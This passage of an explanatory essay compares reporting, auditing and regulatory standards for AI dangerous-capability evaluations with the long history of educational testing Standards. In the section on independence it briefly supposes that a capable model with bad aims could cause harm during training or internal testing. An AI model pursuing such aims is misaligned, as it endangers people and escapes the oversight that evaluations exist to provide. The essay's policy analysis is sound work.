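In August 2025, Tegan McCaslin, Jide Alaga and colleagues published STREAM, a reporting standard that would fill several of these gaps. It covers chemical and biological benchmarks, and 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies advised on it. A developer that follows STREAM explains how each test relates to a threat, how people wrote the questions and marked the answers, which version of the model took the test, and what the evaluators did to draw out its ability. The developer also reports the uncertainty in each score, compares it with human performance, and describes what results would have changed its conclusion. The last item is particularly useful because it can expose a developer that would have called the model safe whatever it scored. But STREAM only covers reporting, so a developer could satisfy it by honestly describing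 a poor test.

Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI send a *model report* to regulators at the European Commission's AI Office when they put a model on the market. The report must justify the release and describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Companies update the report at least every six months for their most capable models. *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, notes that the code also requires evaluations to demonstrate reproducibility, internal validity and external validity (whether results hold in real conditions).

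The model report must also include at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so officials see some of what the model did as well as its score. Five samples are enough to reveal a widespread fault but not an occasional one. If graders had mismarked 10% of the answers, five random samples would include no mismarked answers 59% of the time.

The July 2026 *Best Practice* document comes from a network of government AI bodies from nine countries and the EU. It advises outside evaluators on running existing tests that software marks automatically. Evaluators should state what they want to measure, and why, before they start. They should record the model version, the company whose servers ran it, the settings, and whether safeguards were on. The company matters because the same model can have materially different capabilities when different companies run it.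 Evaluators should also number each version of the test and keep complete logs, including those of any AI judge.

The elicitation advice from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science would address a common weakness of system cards. Evaluators should record every setting they tried, including those they rejected, and should not tune prompts on the questions they use for the final score. As a starting point, the network suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and keeping 20–30% for the final test, though it accepts that the right split depends on how many questions there are. Testing on fewer questions makes the score less precise. On a 200-question benchmark, keeping 25% leaves 50 questions. For a model that passes 30% of them, the standard error would be about 6.5 percentage points, compared with 3.2 for the full set.

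Its main omission is how to interpret results, which is central to the Standards. It also excludes tests of agents, attempts to break safeguards, human uplift trials and tests of how a model tends to behave. An evaluator could therefore follow all of its advice and still have no guidance on whether a score justifies releasing a model.

### Publishing results question by question

Even in a thorough report, the developer chooses which statistics to present. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) proposes that evaluators publish the underlying data by default, whenever legal and ethical. For every question, the release would contain the original wording, the exact input the model received, the test conditions, the response and the score. Every test run already produces this information, but evaluators routinely discard it after calculating the overall result.

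With these data, outsiders could look for wrong answer keys, recalculate the margin of error and check whether the questions measure one trait or several. Stewart and colleagues' audit of HarmBench, for example, required each model's result on each request.

To show that such releases are practical, the paper introduces OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. Some datasets have results from 252 models, but others have results from only 11, which is too few to estimate item difficulty reliably. The archive draws on widely used benchmarks, so it gives more reason to think a common format can work than to think companies would release data from their weapons tests.

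For hazardous tests, a developer could replace the questions with code numbers and publish only which ones each model passed. Outsiders could still calculate the test's reliability and spot questions that strong models fail and weak ones pass. Someone with access to the wording would have to judge whether the questions cover the right steps of an attack.

### What developers can justly withhold

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) accept that many details about safety should remain confidential. Developers already withhold details of how someone might make a chemical or biological weapon. They also have reason to keep secret how their safeguards work, since an attacker could use that information to get past them. Trade secrets and users' data need protection too.

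Whether a detail is hazardous depends more on how much it would help an attacker than on its subject. A question about troubleshooting a dangerous virus, together with its answer, could help an attacker. The number of questions, the margin of error, the share of refusals and the days spent on elicitation would barely help one, and readers need them to judge the result. Scores by topic are a harder case, because attackers could use them to learn which model is best at a particular step. A developer could publish a combined score for several topics and give the separate scores to a reviewer with clearance.

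Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason for withholding evidence that a release is safe. If a company cannot explain its marking method without revealing a trade secret, it can show the method to a reviewer under a confidentiality agreement. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for audits, in which the company's board, and in some cases regulators, receive the full report and the public receives a redacted version. Readers of the redacted version should at least learn what kind of information is missing and who has seen it.

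### How a code without penalties gained force

The Standards became influential because others used them when deciding which tests to buy, fund, accredit or allow. They are not law, and the three associations that publish them do not inspect tests or fine anyone.

Buyers were the first to check test publishers. The *Mental Measurements Yearbook* has published expert reviews of commercial tests since 1938, and the Buros Center for Testing continues the series. In its advice based on the 1999 Standards, Buros lists questions for anyone evaluating a test, such as whether scores are reliable enough for decisions about individuals and how accurate predictions are near the cut score. Buros's *Using a Mental Measurements Yearbook Review and Other Materials* advises buyers to form a committee, study the professional reviews and obtain a copy of the test before choosing it. A publisher with poor evidence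 can therefore lose sales, but only if buyers read the reviews.

Federal law later gave the Standards a stronger role in schools. The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 required states to use tests only for purposes they were valid and reliable for, and consistently with "relevant, nationally recognized professional and technical standards". The act did not name the Standards, but the Department of Education's 2004 guidance used the 1999 edition to explain what validity and reliability required, according to NCSER's *National Profile on Alternate Assessments Based on Alternate Achievement Standards* (2009). The law's successor also sets requirements for state tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Basic Concepts and Technical Considerations in Educational Assessment* (2017).

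The department enforces these requirements through *peer review*, in which outside experts examine a state's evidence. WestEd's *Peer Review of State Assessment Administration* (2019) explains that states must submit documents showing how their tests meet the federal requirements. States take the process seriously because the requirements are tied to federal money for schools.

Reviewers need something more specific than the Standards. Lyons and Hall describe how the Center for Assessment, an American consultancy, built a separate framework for judging state tests. It starts with broad criteria, divides each into claims, and describes what sufficient evidence for each claim would look like. Evaluators first judge the evidence independently and then try to reach a consensus. The framework draws on 9 of the 13 chapters of the Standards, but the centre needed other sources for some practical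 questions about disability, privacy and security. When people complained that a requirement was unrealistic, the centre could usually cite the Standards.

Accreditation works without a legal requirement. A testing programme can ask Buros Center for Testing to examine it and receive a report on what to improve, whether or not it passes. Buros makes an overall judgement and does not require programmes to meet every standard, but several of the standards would be hard for an AI company to meet. Programmes should review their tests statistically at least once a year and show that they use research results, including unfavourable ones, to improve. An organisation that both teaches and tests should separate the two functions administratively and financially when the results have high stakes. The equivalent for an AI developer would be an evaluation team with its own budget and managers, which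 goes further than having different staff do the testing.

Courts gave the Standards force by deciding what counted as adequate evidence. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the US Supreme Court considered a paper mill whose employment tests disproportionately excluded black workers. The Court gave great weight to federal guidelines on such tests, which drew on the American Psychological Association's standards. It found the company's validity study defective, partly because nobody could tell what criteria supervisors had used to rate workers' performance.

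*Debra P. v. Turlington* concerned a basic skills test that Florida pupils had to pass to receive a high-school diploma. After three rounds of testing, about 20% of black seniors had still not passed, compared with about 2% of white seniors. In 1981 a federal appeals court held that the state could not withhold diplomas based on a test of material that schools had not taught. Florida then surveyed teachers and pupils, collected reports from school districts and sent teams to visit schools. The courts accepted this as evidence that schools taught the material, and let the requirement take effect. The law also influenced the code, since the 1985 Standards included a matching rule that graduation tests should cover only what pupils had had the opportunity to learn.

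Experts also cite the Standards in legal disputes. *Expert Report of Gregory Cizek* lists the 2014 Standards among the professional guidelines its conclusions are based on.

Litigation would probably do less to improve dangerous-capability tests than school tests. A pupil denied a diploma knows about it and can sue at once. If a faulty test clears a dangerous AI model, nobody may notice until someone misuses the model, and the victims may never learn that a better test would have prevented the misuse. Regulators therefore need to check the evidence before anyone can show they were harmed.

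### Who checks AI evaluators now

Governments and private evaluators already test some models before release. The British and American government institutes found safety problems that developers then fixed, according to Brundage and colleagues. But much of this work depends on the companies' consent. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, former METR researcher Lawrence Chan says that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side." Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a model instead of weeks. They often share one connection with other testers, can send only a limited number of requests, and cannot run large tests in the time available.

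Money limits outside testing too. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request to build a harder hacking test from serious, unpublished software flaws. Each can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so a test with ten of them could cost up to $1 million before anyone ran it.

The EU has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate models itself and restrict their access to the market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Code of Practice is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it, but the Act still applies to companies that did not sign. As in federal peer review, the law sets a general duty and a separate document describes how to meet it. But state officials under review can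 draw on decades of experience with school tests, while EU officials and developers are still learning what good evidence about a frontier model looks like.

In the United States, federal agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified process for measuring frontier models' capabilities, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*. Classification would keep dangerous test questions secret and let the government use what its intelligence agencies know about real attacks. It would also make the tests hard to check unless the agencies let cleared outside experts review them.

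### Independence and access

Developers have good reasons to test their own models. They can examine a model's internal activity, test it repeatedly during training and fix a fault the same day. Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, argues that public release is no longer the important threshold, because a capable model with bad aims could cause harm during training or internal tests. Only people inside the company, or outsiders with unusually good access, can test a model that early.

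The developer also has the most to gain from a favourable result. Brundage and colleagues add that people in a close-knit team may stop voicing doubts even when nobody intends to mislead. An outsider can object more easily but usually knows less about how the developer trained and tested the model. More access can help, but an auditor who relies on one company for fees and future access may avoid upsetting it.

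They propose that private auditors examine confidential information and publish their conclusions. The auditors would check both the company's claims and its practices. For example, if a company states that it spent 30 days on elicitation, the auditor could inspect the logs and judge whether 30 days was enough. The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how far readers can rely on an audit.

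| Level | What the audit involves | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The best of current practice, relying heavily on information from the company | Baseline for frontier AI |
| 2 | More access to confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader view of its risks | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| 3 and 4 | Fewer assumptions still, until at level 4 the auditors can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

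To protect their independence, auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to seek out a lenient auditor. A separate body, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The proposal doesn't settle who should pay auditors, but it calls for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company. One option would be a levy on all frontier developers, which an independent body would use to pay the auditors it assigns.

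Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI models or could gain business from audits, so they have a stake in the idea. The paper's argument relies on experience in other industries, because nobody has yet run a high-level audit of a frontier developer. The contributors acknowledge that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise, and that its costs could put responsible companies at a disadvantage if others do not take part.

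A developer should keep testing its model throughout training, because an auditor who arrives shortly before release is too late to prevent harm inside the company. But the public has little reason to accept the developer's own judgement that the model is below the danger threshold. So an outside auditor should be able to choose some of the tests, inspect the logs and publish a conclusion without the company's approval.

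### Can a slow code govern fast-changing tests?

The associations have revised the Standards every 8 to 15 years, while a frontier hacking test may become too easy within months. A code revised that slowly could not usefully specify which benchmark to use or how much computing time to allow. Models would outgrow the list before the drafters had agreed on it, and a developer could comply with the code by passing an obsolete test.

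Other organisations also take time to adopt a code, which adds to the delay. The Buros Center for Testing still bases its online advice on the 1999 edition, and promises in a note to update it to match the 2014 one. A code published quickly can still have gaps. The international network produced its *Best Practice* document within two years of its founding but left out tests of agents, which now provide much of the evidence about cyberattacks.

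On the other hand, much of the Standards does not depend on any particular test. Developers had to state the intended use, report the error and justify the cut score in 1985, and they still do. Slow revision gives critics time to object, makes the result harder for any one company to dismiss, and lets people plan. Reviewers at the Center for Assessment could defend a demanding requirement by citing an established code, which would have been harder if the code had changed every few months. A developer would also have some reason to complain if the rules changed halfway through an evaluation.

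In American education law, Congress required tests to be consistent with recognised professional standards but didn't name an edition, so the Department of Education could update its guidance when the profession updated its code. AI regulators could similarly write a short code of lasting principles, with technical annexes that expire after, say, six months. The annexes could list tests that have become too easy, known ways of cheating and the minimum effort for elicitation. Brundage and colleagues suggest something similar for audit findings, which would lapse automatically when an important assumption behind them no longer held.

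The annexes would be easier to manipulate than the code. Few people know enough to write them, and many of them work for the companies that would have to comply. A company about to release a model could press for an easier test and present the change as a technical update. To limit this, the drafting body could publish the reasons for each change and require approval from at least one reviewer with no ties to a developer. It could also apply easier tests only to models whose evaluation had not yet begun. Stricter tests could take effect immediately if someone discovered a serious flaw in the old ones.
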